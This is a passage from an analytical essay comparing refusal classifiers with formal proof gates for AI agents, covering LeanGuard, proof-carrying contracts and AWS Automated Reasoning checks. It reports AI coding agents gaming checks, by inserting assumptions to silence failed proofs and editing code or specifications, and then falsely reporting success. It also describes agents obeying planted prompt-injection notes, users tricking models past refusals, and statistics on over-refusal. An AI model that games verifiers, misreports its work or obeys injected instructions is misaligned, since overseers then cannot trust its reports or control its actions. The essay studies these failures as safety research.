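The other six showed no clear effect. For some models, the gap shrank greatly once Kireyev compared similar requests. Users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue than users it answered, but only 3 points less likely after this adjustment. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

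The method assumes that nothing outside the wording and the risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. For six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal, so those results look robust, more so than the other seven.

The larger problem is that the numbers may not apply to today's products. The logs date from 2023 to 2025, and their users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on free research sites. Kireyev warns against assuming effects of the same size in consumer products. The two early Claude models in the data had too few refusals for a precise estimate, so the study provides almost no evidence about Anthropic, whose classifiers are the best documented. Kireyev also measured only outright refusals, and fallbacks probably drive fewer people away.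 The study covers requests with some sign of risk, so it measures the effect of refusals in general, not of over-refusal alone.

Users who wrote again after a refusal were often still trying to get past it. When Kireyev had an AI judge sort their messages, 58% of the non-empty ones repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick the model into complying. The table may therefore understate how many users the refusals left dissatisfied. The study does not follow anyone beyond the conversation, so it can't show how many cancelled an account.

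Even so, the method lets a company estimate how many users it loses by refusing, since labelling the refusals costs only about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. No equally cheap method estimates the harm that the refusals prevented. Kireyev acknowledges that an operator could use the tool to raise engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests, and asks those who use it to report both the users lost and the harm prevented.

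### How LeanGuard decides

No comparable study follows the users of a proof gate. The nearest evidence comes from *LEANGUARD*, in which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a gate they built for AI agents that act through software tools, for example to issue refunds. They wrote its policy in Lean, a programming language whose checker can also verify mathematical proofs.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to exchange an item, and a note hidden in the shop's data tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The agent follows the note and proposes the exchange with that card. LeanGuard intercepts the call, ignores the note, and reads the order and the account from the shop's own records. It blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen,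 and the corrected call goes through.

The decision follows a fixed formula:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies, and no part of the check ran into an error.

A permit makes it possible to allow a type of action. A requirement adds a condition, which can refer to earlier events, for example that the agent looked up the order before changing it. The last clause makes the gate fail-closed, so it blocks the call if a record is missing or malformed.

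LeanGuard includes a proof that the program evaluating the policy formula allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning. Lean checks that proof once, when the policy is built. At run time the gate evaluates rules without searching for a proof, so no call fails because a prover ran out of time. The Linux kernel's verifier, by contrast, rejects some safe programs because it cannot establish that they are safe. LeanGuard blocks calls because of the policy, missing evidence, or tools whose effects the policy does not describe.

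That makes it a favourable case for proof gates. Any pressure to loosen the gate here would also arise at a gate that must search for proofs, and failed searches would add to it.

### How much work the gate stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five models from the Qwen family attempted 278 tasks each. Without a gate, they completed 72.7% of the tasks. When LeanGuard's denials included explanations, they completed 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). With denials that lacked explanations, the rate fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

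The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% means about 25 fewer completed tasks out of 1,390. In the runs without a gate, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had given consent. The number of conversations in which the gate stopped violations was therefore roughly equal to the number of completed tasks lost. Whether an owner would accept that trade depends on how much harm a violation does, and a wrongly cancelled flight does more harm than making a customer phone.

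Success fell by 7.9 points in the shop but rose slightly in the other two settings. Some of the loss may come from one shop rule that lets an agent modify an order only once. The rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls across the two gated runs.

LeanGuard reduced success on legitimate tasks far more on a second benchmark, DTap, which tests whether attackers can get an agent to do what they want, either by instructing it directly or by planting instructions in material it reads. The researchers ran LeanGuard in a read-only setting, where agents could look up records but not change them. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, and planted ones 3.8%, down from 22.3%.

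Nearly all of that loss came from the permissions. The models solved 1,918 legitimate tasks without the gate that they failed with it. In 992 of these tasks, the gate denied the registration of a medical patient, and in another 810 it first stopped a change that nobody had authorized or approved. Only 103 first ran into missing records, incompletely described tools or similar failures. In the telecom part of DTap, where legitimate tasks rarely change a record, the models completed 75.1% of those tasks without the gate and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

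Proof gates also face pressure to loosen. A gate that cuts useful work by three quarters is about as unsellable as the early Anthropic classifier that refused 44% of its traffic. Any business would change the setting within days, and it would be right to, because an agent that books flights needs permission to book flights. In the DTap tests, the pressure would have been to expand the list of permissions, and an owner in a hurry might grant more than the work needs.

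For some blocked calls, the owner has no obvious permission to grant. Across the guarded DTap runs, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general operating system commands, which can do nearly anything, and another 835 were stock orders without a stated price. An owner who wants these to pass has to describe the tool in more detail, forbid the open-ended version, or let it through unchecked. Letting it through takes almost no work, while a more detailed description requires specialists.

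### A denial can name the broken rule

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 and the user has turned off automatic switching, the user can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's help page. The user may learn a broad category, such as biology, but the classifier relies on a learned score, so there is no written condition to meet. Anthropic also has a reason to withhold detailed explanations, which would help people looking for a way through. It bills for some blocked biology requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

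A formal gate can report which rule failed when it denies an action. LeanGuard sends the agent the rule's name and a hint in plain English, such as an instruction to ask the customer to confirm. Telling the agent how to pass is much less risky with a formal gate than with a classifier, because an agent that obtains a genuine confirmation has done what the rule was for. But if the rule doesn't fully capture what its owner cares about, a precise explanation may lead the agent straight to the gap. In the tests, an AI judge found breaches of the benchmark's written policy in 6.5% of conversations with explanations and 5.6% with bare denials, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge often erred, so this is weak evidence that explanations don't lead to more breaches.

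Most blocked calls had some legitimate alternative. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy denials on τ²-bench by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Denials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that the agent is allowed to use | 534 | 33% |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | 18% |
| Different details in the same call | 252 | 16% |
| The customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
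| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | 12% |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | 9% |

In principle, about four in five denials could have led to an acceptable action, but the agents managed this much less often. After a bare denial, they later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the denied actions (34). With an explanation, they did so for 9.1% (48). Explanations also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, largely because agents stopped repeating themselves. Overall task success was 2 points higher with explanations than with bare denials, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with explanations, probably also by chance.

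The researchers' second remedy was to have Lean search for the correction itself. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, Lean can try smaller amounts and prove that 40 is acceptable. It returns a changed call only with a proof that the policy allows it. It repaired 88 of the 252 denials that different details could fix, about 35%, in a median time of two milliseconds. Those 88 repairs covered about 5% of all policy denials.

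Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original means of payment, which satisfies the policy but may not please a customer who wanted the money elsewhere. The researchers also ran the repairs after the conversations had ended, so no agent received one. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, which suggests the repairs were often sensible.

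Explanation and repair can reduce blocked work without weakening a rule, but so far they recover only a small part of it. The agents tested were fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Stronger models might use the explanations better, but that is a guess, since Sankar and colleagues tested only one family of models.

### Who complains

Refusal classifiers annoy members of the public, who can post about it. When LeanGuard blocks a call, the public usually sees only an agent that asks another question or fails to finish the job, and the customer then complains about the shop. The developers who built the agent and the staff who run it see the blocks themselves.

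Proof gates have fewer owners than a chatbot has users, but those owners have more power over the safeguard. As Kireyev points out, a business that builds on another company's chatbot cannot adjust its refusals, so it can only complain or switch supplier. A company that runs its own gate can change the policy the same day without telling anyone outside. Fewer public complaints about proof gates would therefore not show that owners were leaving them unchanged.

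The shop also bears much of the harm that its gate prevents, since it loses its own money when a refund goes to the wrong person. The log of blocked calls records what the agent tried to do. On τ²-bench, the log included 338 attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 calls involving records that were not the customer's. Such a log gives the shop evidence of danger that a refusal classifier's owner rarely has. It doesn't prove that the gate averted harm, since some customers might have confirmed if asked, but staff can use it to defend the gate.

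This advantage disappears when the harm falls on somebody else. If an agent's mistake exposes strangers' medical records or releases dangerous software, the gate's owner is in much the same position as a chatbot company, because the owner bears the burden of every block while others get the benefit.

### Buyers who want strictness

Some buyers may prefer a gate that nobody can easily relax. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) argues this for finance and proposes a Lean gate for trading agents. Its main example is SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires US brokers to have controls that stop orders above set credit or capital limits before they reach the market. Rashie cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when an algorithm ran unchecked. On this view, a learned filter that catches 99.9% of bad trades is inadequate because the broker cannot guarantee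 compliance.

The argument is right that the two cases differ. A regulator can ask to see a broker's trading limit, and a broker who removes it to please a trader takes a legal risk that no chatbot company takes by answering more chemistry questions. Lenders also have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, which is easier with a named rule than with a score.

It proves less than Rashie claims, however. The paper quotes the rule as requiring controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, which does not mean mathematical certainty. An ordinary program can compare an order with a limit, so the rule creates demand for hard limits but not necessarily for proofs. The broker also has to choose the limit. The paper is a proposal with no measurements of its own, so it offers no evidence that firms would keep such a gate strict once it blocked profitable trades.

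Its plan for introducing the gate might still reduce the pressure. The gate would first run in "shadow mode", checking actions after the event and blocking nothing, while staff compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The owner would then find many mistaken rules before they stopped any work. But the trial would also show how much business each rule would block, and the owner could drop the rules that block the most before anyone could object.

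### Rivals, and which pressures carry over

Competition is the hardest part of the process to test for proof gates, because few buyers yet compare them. Sankar and colleagues give a rough idea of such a comparison by running LeanGuard and ToolSafe, a guard that uses a trained model, on the same τ²-bench tasks. ToolSafe completed 71.6% of the tasks and let through a forbidden action in 1.6% of conversations, while LeanGuard with explanations completed 70.9% and let through none. LeanGuard's zero follows from its design, since the researchers counted violations by LeanGuard's own rules. A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would choose ToolSafe, or no guard at all, but ToolSafe completed only about ten more tasks than LeanGuard out of 1,390. That is a much weaker incentive to switch than Fable 5's refusal of a third of the tasks on a public test.

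The visible losses from blocked work are therefore the pressure most likely to carry over from classifiers to proof gates. Owners learn of these losses from staff and sales figures instead of public anger, and the losses can be severe, as the DTap results show. As with classifiers, owners may not see the harm a gate prevents, but only where others would have borne it. Competition probably also pushes owners to loosen proof gates, but no evidence yet shows how strongly.

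The pressure to loosen should vary widely between gates. A shop whose gate checks refunds loses its own money if it loosens the rules, its agents can often ask the customer for missing information, and it loses few sales because of the gate. A software company whose gate stops its coding agents from running commands that the policy cannot describe loses working time every day, has no quick way to correct a blocked command, and may never hear about the damage a bad command does to its customers. If owners loosen proof gates as chatbot companies loosened classifiers, the software company is more likely to do so first. This remains a prediction, since LeanGuard has so far run only on benchmarks with simulated customers.

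## What can be loosened in a gate that has no threshold?

The owner of a refusal classifier can retrain it, raise its threshold, rewrite its policy or let vetted users bypass it. A proof gate produces no score, so it has no threshold to raise. Its owner still has to choose five settings, and relaxing four of them can let bad outputs through.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate in which all five are easy to find. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. A formal contract caps spending at €2,000, lets the passport go only to the consulate and rules out hotels rated below 7 out of 10. Before each tool call, such as booking a room, the agent must submit a proof that the call complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

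### Five settings

The looser versions in the last column are invented.

| Setting | In the travel contract | A looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Class of outputs checked | Every tool call the agent makes | Only calls that spend money |
| Specification | At most €2,000, among other clauses | At most €2,500 |
| Trusted assumptions | A booking never costs more than its stated amount | Hotels also never cancel |
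| Proof budget | The time the agent has to find a proof | Twice as long |
| Rule for undecided outputs | No proof, no call | The call runs unless someone shows that it breaks a clause |

Waivers don't need a separate row because the other rows cover them. Releasing one output without proof amounts to exempting a class with one member, and accepting one unproved step amounts to adding a trusted assumption.

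Together the settings determine what gets out:

released outputs = unchecked outputs + proved outputs + undecided outputs, if the gate is fail-open.

They also determine what the gate guarantees. If the gate is fail-closed and the trusted assumptions are true, every checked output it releases satisfies the specification.

### Four ways to guarantee less

For each call, the gate in the travel example works out the statement that the agent must prove. In simplified form it reads:

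for every outcome that the tool's description allows, the contract's clauses hold.

An owner can make this statement true of more calls by weakening the clauses. Raising the cap to €2,500 lets through every trip that costs between the old cap and the new one. Blocking those trips was correct under the old rule, but the new guarantee no longer excludes them. The change is a correction if the family always meant to allow €2,500.

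The owner can also shorten the list of outcomes that the description allows, which adds a trusted assumption. Suppose the agent has spent €1,900 and proposes a room for €95. If the description states that no booking costs more than its stated amount, the agent can prove that the total stays within €2,000. If the hotel then adds €10 in tourist tax, the family has spent €2,005 even though the call had a valid proof. An empty list of outcomes would make the statement true of every call, so Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof that at least one outcome is possible.

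Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how fast an uncertain assumption weakens a guarantee. If the model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

If the gate checks a smaller class of outputs, the statement stays the same but applies to fewer calls. If the contract covered only spending, for example, the agent could send the passport anywhere, and every proof would still be correct.

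A fail-open gate, which releases undecided outputs, no longer requires evidence that an output is safe. It guarantees only that the solver did not refute the output in the time allowed. Releasing undecided outputs is tempting because solvers can run out of time on seemingly easy questions, as Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel (2024) point out in *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers*.

### Why the proof budget is different

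The time spent searching for a proof is not part of the statement to be proved. Whatever the time limit, every output the gate proves has a proof that the checker accepted, so if the checker is sound, the output satisfies the specification, given the assumptions. Doubling the limit can therefore add provable outputs, but none that violate the specification. The same holds for replacing the prover with a better one, which changes only which proofs are found.

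In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) calls this a "safe-side asymmetry". Deng's system lets an AI agent report a task as finished only after a series of checks has run and passed. In a small trial, the agent completed two of four coding tasks correctly but couldn't report them because a 15-minute deadline expired before the last check. A longer deadline would probably have let it report both. In a much larger trial, the agent falsely reported success in 10 of 1,050 runs. Deng attributes these false reports to plans whose checks didn't cover everything the goal required, which is a fault in the specification.

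A longer search also causes problems when an agent is acting in the world, because prices and bookings can change while the agent looks for a proof. In the travel example, the agent therefore has to state how many system updates its proof allows for and prove that the call is safe after any of them. More time means more possible situations to cover, so the agent needs a harder proof for the same guarantee.

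A limit on how long a program may run is part of the specification, though it can look like a proof budget. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares the rule that a program must never open a safe with the rule that it must not open the safe within its first hour. A checker can always settle the second rule by running the program for an hour, but a program that opens the safe after 61 minutes satisfies it.

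### When a better prover changes more than the budget

The argument depends on a trustworthy check of each proof. Many gates instead accept a solver's report that no violating values exist. Anyone can test violating values that a solver finds, but a report that there are none leaves nothing to test. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found soundness defects in five solvers. One was z3, which Verus relies on and which had reported that no solution existed when one did. So an owner who accepts such reports and switches to a faster solver also changes a trusted assumption.

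Philipp's remedy is to require a certificate, a step-by-step record of the solver's reasoning that a small, verified checker can follow. The checker may reject a correct certificate, which in Philipp's words "costs coverage, never soundness". Philipp also found soundness defects in three existing checkers.

AI provers can also appear to succeed by changing another setting. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failed proofs by inserting an assumption and then reported success. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a set of verification tasks for AI models, rejected some proofs that passed the verifier, because the model had edited the code or the specification.

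Software can catch much of this. Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, so a reviewer can see whether someone has added a false one. *ProofEvolve* (2026), a paper on an AI system for proving theorems, reports rechecking the system's proofs this way and finding no false successes. Without such a check, an owner can't be sure that a higher pass rate comes from better proofs.

### How much can a larger budget release?

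Past a certain point, more time seems to help little. *ProofCoder* (2026), an AI system for verifying software, stops each attempt after 200,000 generated tokens (word fragments) or 30 minutes per lemma, because early experiments showed diminishing gains beyond roughly those limits. In *TLA-Verus*, solver timeouts, empty replies and crashes together accounted for only 3 of 1,989 samples. The models kept writing proofs that failed until they ran out of attempts. ProofEvolve solved four problems only with double the usual budget, but its runs involve chance, so the extra budget may not have been the reason.

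Better provers have made a much larger difference. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate on DafnyBench, a test in which models restore missing proof hints, rose from about 68% to about 89%. The models tested later solved about 96% between them. On VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming problems, the best model originally proved 13.95% on its first attempt. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reran the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it failed on only one. They also tested nine models on ten sample theorems at five levels of effort. Current models proved nearly all of the theorems at every level, and more effort mostly raised the cost.

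These results probably overstate what a real gate would gain. Benchmark problems are usually known to be provable. But some of the outputs a gate leaves undecided are violations, and others depend on a fact that nobody has supplied, so no prover could pass either kind.

Rice's theorem also implies that no budget is enough for a sound gate to certify every harmless program. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a certificate from the gate that it is harmless, and opens the safe only if it finds one. A sound gate can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe.

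An owner doesn't need the gate to pass every safe program, though. Pérez-Acle separates the outputs a gate must release from those it may release. A gate does its job if it releases everything in the first group and nothing forbidden. For a shop, the first group might be ordinary refunds, which are easy to prove safe. If the budget is enough to prove those, the shop has little reason to change the other settings.

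### An invented day at a gate

Suppose an AI system submits 10,000 outputs a day to a fail-closed gate. The gate proves 9,400, refutes 200 and leaves 400 undecided. Ten of the undecided outputs violate the specification, but nobody knows which. The gate therefore blocks 600 outputs, 390 of which satisfy the specification.

The owner wants to block less and considers five changes, each on its own:

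| Change | Extra outputs released | Violations of the original specification among them |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Allow a longer time limit | 300 | 0 |
| (b) Release undecided outputs | 400 | 10 |
| (c) Weaken one clause | 150 | 150 |
| (d) Exempt a class of 1,000 outputs | 60 | 21 |
| (e) Accept a convenient assumption without proof | 250 | 0 if it is true, 4 if it is false |

The longer limit leaves 100 undecided outputs, which still include all ten violations. This makes the next concession less attractive, because one in ten undecided outputs is now a violation, up from one in 40.

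**Releasing undecided outputs** admits ten violations on this day, but that number may rise. Pérez-Acle tested a simple fail-open check on random programs, running each for a fixed number of steps and permitting it if nothing forbidden had happened. Among unsafe programs 24 instructions long, the check let through 30.2% with a limit of 8 steps and 0.2% with a limit of 32. Every checker that stopped early failed every time against programs written to defeat it. Once people learn that a timeout means release, some may write outputs that time out.

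Weakening the clause releases 150 outputs that the gate had refuted. All of them violate the old specification and none violates the new one, so a report that counts only current violations would show zero. We can't tell from these counts whether the old clause was too strict or the new one is too loose.

**The exemption** covers a typical tenth of the day's outputs, or 1,000. The gate would have proved 940 of these, refuted 20 and left 40 undecided, and one of the undecided outputs is a violation. The exemption therefore lets through only 60 extra outputs, 21 of them violations. An owner would more likely make this change for speed than to let more outputs through, since the 1,000 outputs no longer wait for a check.

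**The assumption** is the hardest change to notice afterwards. If it is false, the gate lists the four violations as proved.

Giving the prover more time is the safest change, but it takes more computing. Another 30 minutes for each of the 400 undecided outputs would take up to 200 machine-hours a day. The other changes add almost no computing, and exempting a class reduces it. More time also doesn't help the 200 refuted outputs, so if the complaints are about those, the owner has to change something else. Some gates, such as LeanGuard, have no proof budget to raise, so an owner who is under pressure to block less has to change other settings.

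### How this differs from a classifier

For a gate that uses a learned classifier, the closest equivalent to a better prover is a better classifier. In an early evaluation, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a broad test of general knowledge but 26.05% of those in a graduate-level test. At the same resistance to attack, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. Better training can therefore reduce both false flags and misses, but it isn't guaranteed to, so the company has to measure misses again after each round of training. A new prover can't add misses at a gate with a sound checker, however bad the prover is.

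Relaxing any of the gate's other four settings is more like raising a classifier's threshold, since more outputs get through and the owner has less to rely on. Unlike a classifier's owner, though, a gate's owner can relieve some of the pressure to loosen it without accepting either effect.

### Steps and slides

A developer can set a new threshold without describing in words what it will release. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, chose a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then set the thresholds of two of their systems to match it.

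To weaken a specification, someone has to write a new clause. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, and can use a solver to look for an output that the new clause accepts and the old one rejects. The other three changes that weaken the guarantee are also written down, such as a new axiom, a new exemption or a different instruction for timeouts. In Philipp's system, people and reviewing agents check each specification, and software then blocks the AI agents that work from it from changing it. Another tool compares the unproved assumptions in the code with a written list and raises an error if they differ.

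The contrast isn't absolute. A gate can contain numbers, such as a spending cap, which an owner could raise by €10 a month. The rule for undecided cases can contain them too. In *Taming Z3 query times*, a proposal on the forum of LLVM, a family of compiler tools, a developer suggests dropping a group of bug reports after the solver has hit its resource limit five times, and admits to having no data behind this "arbitrary decision". Classifiers have written policies as well as thresholds, and Anthropic rewrote one of those policies for the August change to biology.

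Discrete changes should make loosening rarer if each one needs an author, a reason and approval, but they could also make each loosening larger. Suppose the owner in the invented example wants to release 50 more outputs a day. With a classifier, the owner could raise the threshold until 50 more got through. At the gate, the smallest change that weakens the guarantee releases 60 outputs, 21 of them violations, and the others release at least 150. An owner might resist for months and then make a much bigger change than the complaints warranted.

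Individual waivers weaken both arguments. An owner who can release one output at a time can loosen a gate almost as gradually as one can loosen a classifier, and a thousand waivers may attract less attention than one edited clause. The size of the steps therefore depends on what the gate's designers allow.

No study has compared how often owners loosen refusal classifiers and formal verification gates. The classifier record only weakly supports the idea that a sliding threshold leads to gradual loosening, since the best-documented changes came in large, announced steps. However, companies may also have made small, unannounced adjustments.

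The prediction that discrete changes make each loosening larger seems safer than the prediction that they make loosening rarer. How often loosening happens depends on how hard the settings are to edit, and proofs don't protect the settings. When Philipp planted faults to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the ordinary software that guarded the specifications and the list of assumptions leaked in six places. Philipp fixed the leaks and reran the tests. An owner who wants to loosen a gate doesn't need a leak, though, because the owner decides what the ordinary software allows.

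## Do gates sold as formal still contain a learned threshold?

The travel agency's agent and LeanGuard's shop agent act through tool calls, which reach the gate as named actions with amounts and account numbers attached. A chatbot answers in English, which a solver can't check until it is translated into logic. Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells as part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for AI applications, use language models to do this translation.

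AWS has advertised the checks as the opposite of a learned filter, writing in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver but not of the language models that supply its input.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract a policy from it. The policy consists of if-then rules and a list of variables, each with a plain-English description. Staff can then review, test and correct the policy. Language models also translate each new answer every time the checks run.

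AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example with one rule:

    if the employee is full-time and has worked more than 12 months,
    then the employee is eligible for parental leave

An employee writes that they are full-time, have been there for 18 months and want to know whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. In the translation step, several language models separately turn this exchange into two premises and a claim:

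    premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18
    claim: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

In the validation step, a solver checks whether the claim follows from the rule and the premises. It does, because a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service must be eligible, so the verdict is VALID.

Only the validation step is mathematically sound. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and promises a correct result only if it is correct. Suppose the employee left for six months in the middle of those 18, and the handbook counts only continuous service. If the variable's description says just "how long the employee has worked", every model could reasonably write 18. The solver would then correctly prove that somebody with 18 months' service is eligible, even though this employee isn't.

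The solver can still catch errors that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues at AWS) describes a park with a senior discount, a processing fee and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. A visitor with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models, both since superseded, approved the answer because they assumed that credits wouldn't help. The solver found a combination of credits and cash that costs about $35.34.

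### Seven verdicts

The checks can return seven verdicts, and AWS suggests how an application should handle each:

| Verdict | Meaning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Serve the answer |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | Rewrite the answer, and block it if rewriting keeps failing |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim is consistent with them but doesn't follow | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
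| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | Ask the user, then check the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few models agreed on a translation | Ask the user to clarify |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the processing limits | Shorten it, or tell the user that the check failed |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable in the policy | Serve the answer unchecked, or use another filter |

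SATISFIABLE means that the solver found one case in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, as it would have if the employee had not mentioned working full-time. By contrast, the last three verdicts mean that the solver reached no conclusion about the text.

Even a VALID verdict covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. The checks will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the application has to look for that list. AWS's sample code for combining several findings picks the worst one and ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as milder than VALID, so an answer with one proved part and one untranslated part comes out as valid.

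According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the checks run in detect mode only, so they return findings and the customer's application decides whether to block an answer. AWS suggests having a language model rewrite a rejected answer two to five times and, if it still fails, returning either a fallback message or the best attempt with a warning. The fallback message would make the application fail-closed, while returning the best attempt would release an answer that never passed. On two of the three programming interfaces, if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, the text goes unchecked and no error appears. Customers can therefore build a proof gate with the product, but some may build something looser.

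### The confidence threshold

Because translation can go wrong, the checks compare the models' translations and give each reading a confidence score:

confidence = number of translations that support the reading ÷ number of translations.

The customer sets the minimum score, from 0 to 1, that a reading needs before its verdict counts. According to AWS, a higher threshold produces more TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS results, while a lower one produces fewer but raises the risk of wrong validations. This trade-off is much like the one in setting a refusal classifier's threshold.

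Suppose an employee says they have worked for "2 years". Two models translate this as 24 months, and a third, misled by a vague description, translates it as 2. If all three must agree, which is the default according to An and colleagues, the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. With a threshold of 0.5, the 24-month translation passes and the solver returns VALID, with a warning that one model disagreed. An application that checks only for VALID would show the answer, though AWS's sample code would still stop it. With a threshold of 0.3, the mistaken translation also passes and the warning disappears.

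The score measures agreement, not correctness, so three models that make the same mistake score 1.0. With three models the score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the setting is coarser than a classifier's threshold, but the owner still changes it by typing a number.

AWS advises customers who see too many ambiguous results to improve the variable descriptions before lowering the threshold. In this example, a good description would tell the models to convert years to months. All three would then probably write 24, and the answer would pass at the strictest setting. Like a more accurate classifier, a better description can reduce both kinds of mistake, passing wrong answers and blocking right ones. But writing one takes longer than lowering the threshold, which takes seconds. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), listed the adjustable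 threshold as a new feature that gives "more control over validation strictness".

An and colleagues measured the effect of the setting by running 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents through the checks three times each. Of the 1,689 resulting decisions, 1,131 were on answers that should have passed and 558 on answers that should not have.

| Setting | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved |
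|---|---|---|
| All three models must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Two of three must agree | 191 | 14 |
| One model translates, with no comparison | 317 | 27 |

Dropping from three votes to two released 26 more answers, four of them bad. Numbers this small could be due to chance, though the rise from 10 to 27 probably isn't. The strictest setting approved only 15% of the good answers. An owner who wanted to approve more of them would be tempted to start by lowering the threshold, even though the two-vote setting recovered only 22 of the 962 good answers that the strictest setting had rejected.

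Other remedies worked better. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and with 20 approvals and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. On policies from six businesses, having a model rewrite rejected answers using the solver's feedback raised the share judged VALID from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

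Rewriting a translation until the checker approves it may also let more mistakes through, since each round gives a wrong translation another chance to pass. When An and colleagues had other AI judges examine answers after up to ten rounds, the judges disputed approvals in 6% to 10% of all cases. The judges reject many correct answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals is probably lower.

### What "up to 99% accuracy" can mean

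In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still promised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, mathematical guarantees "rather than probabilistic testing". The two claims must describe different things, because a proof is not 99% correct. The guarantee can apply only to validation, while the percentage must include translation and comes from testing a sample.

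The notice doesn't define the figure. The closest match in the company's research is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

At the strictest setting this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Unlike soundness in the logical sense, this measure allows some wrong approvals. A checker can score well by approving very little. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the share of good answers approved. They chose the measure because customers wanted to know how often a request would receive a wrong approval.

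The same test produces lower figures on other measures. Of the 179 answers that the checks approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, so a customer should not read a VALID verdict as 99% certain. If accuracy means the share of all answers that the checks sorted correctly into valid and not valid, the figure is 42.4%. If "detecting correct responses" means the share of correct answers that the checks approved, it is 14.9%.

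A score near 99% doesn't show that a system proves anything, either. On the same test, three language models without a solver scored 98.2% by reading the document and approving an answer only when all three agreed. They approved about twice as many good answers as the solver-based system, but also three times as many bad ones. The solver-based system could also cite the rules behind each verdict, which matters to an auditor. No human had corrected its policies in this test, so some of its wrong approvals may come from mistakes in the extracted rules. The researchers also made many of the bad answers mechanically, by removing conditions or reversing claims, and real chatbots may make subtler errors.

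### How often translation goes wrong

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) list common mistakes that language models make when translating text for a solver, such as dropping a "not", confusing "every" with "some", leaving out a condition or adding one that the text doesn't contain. They argue that handing the reasoning to a solver moves the risk of error to the translation rather than removing it.

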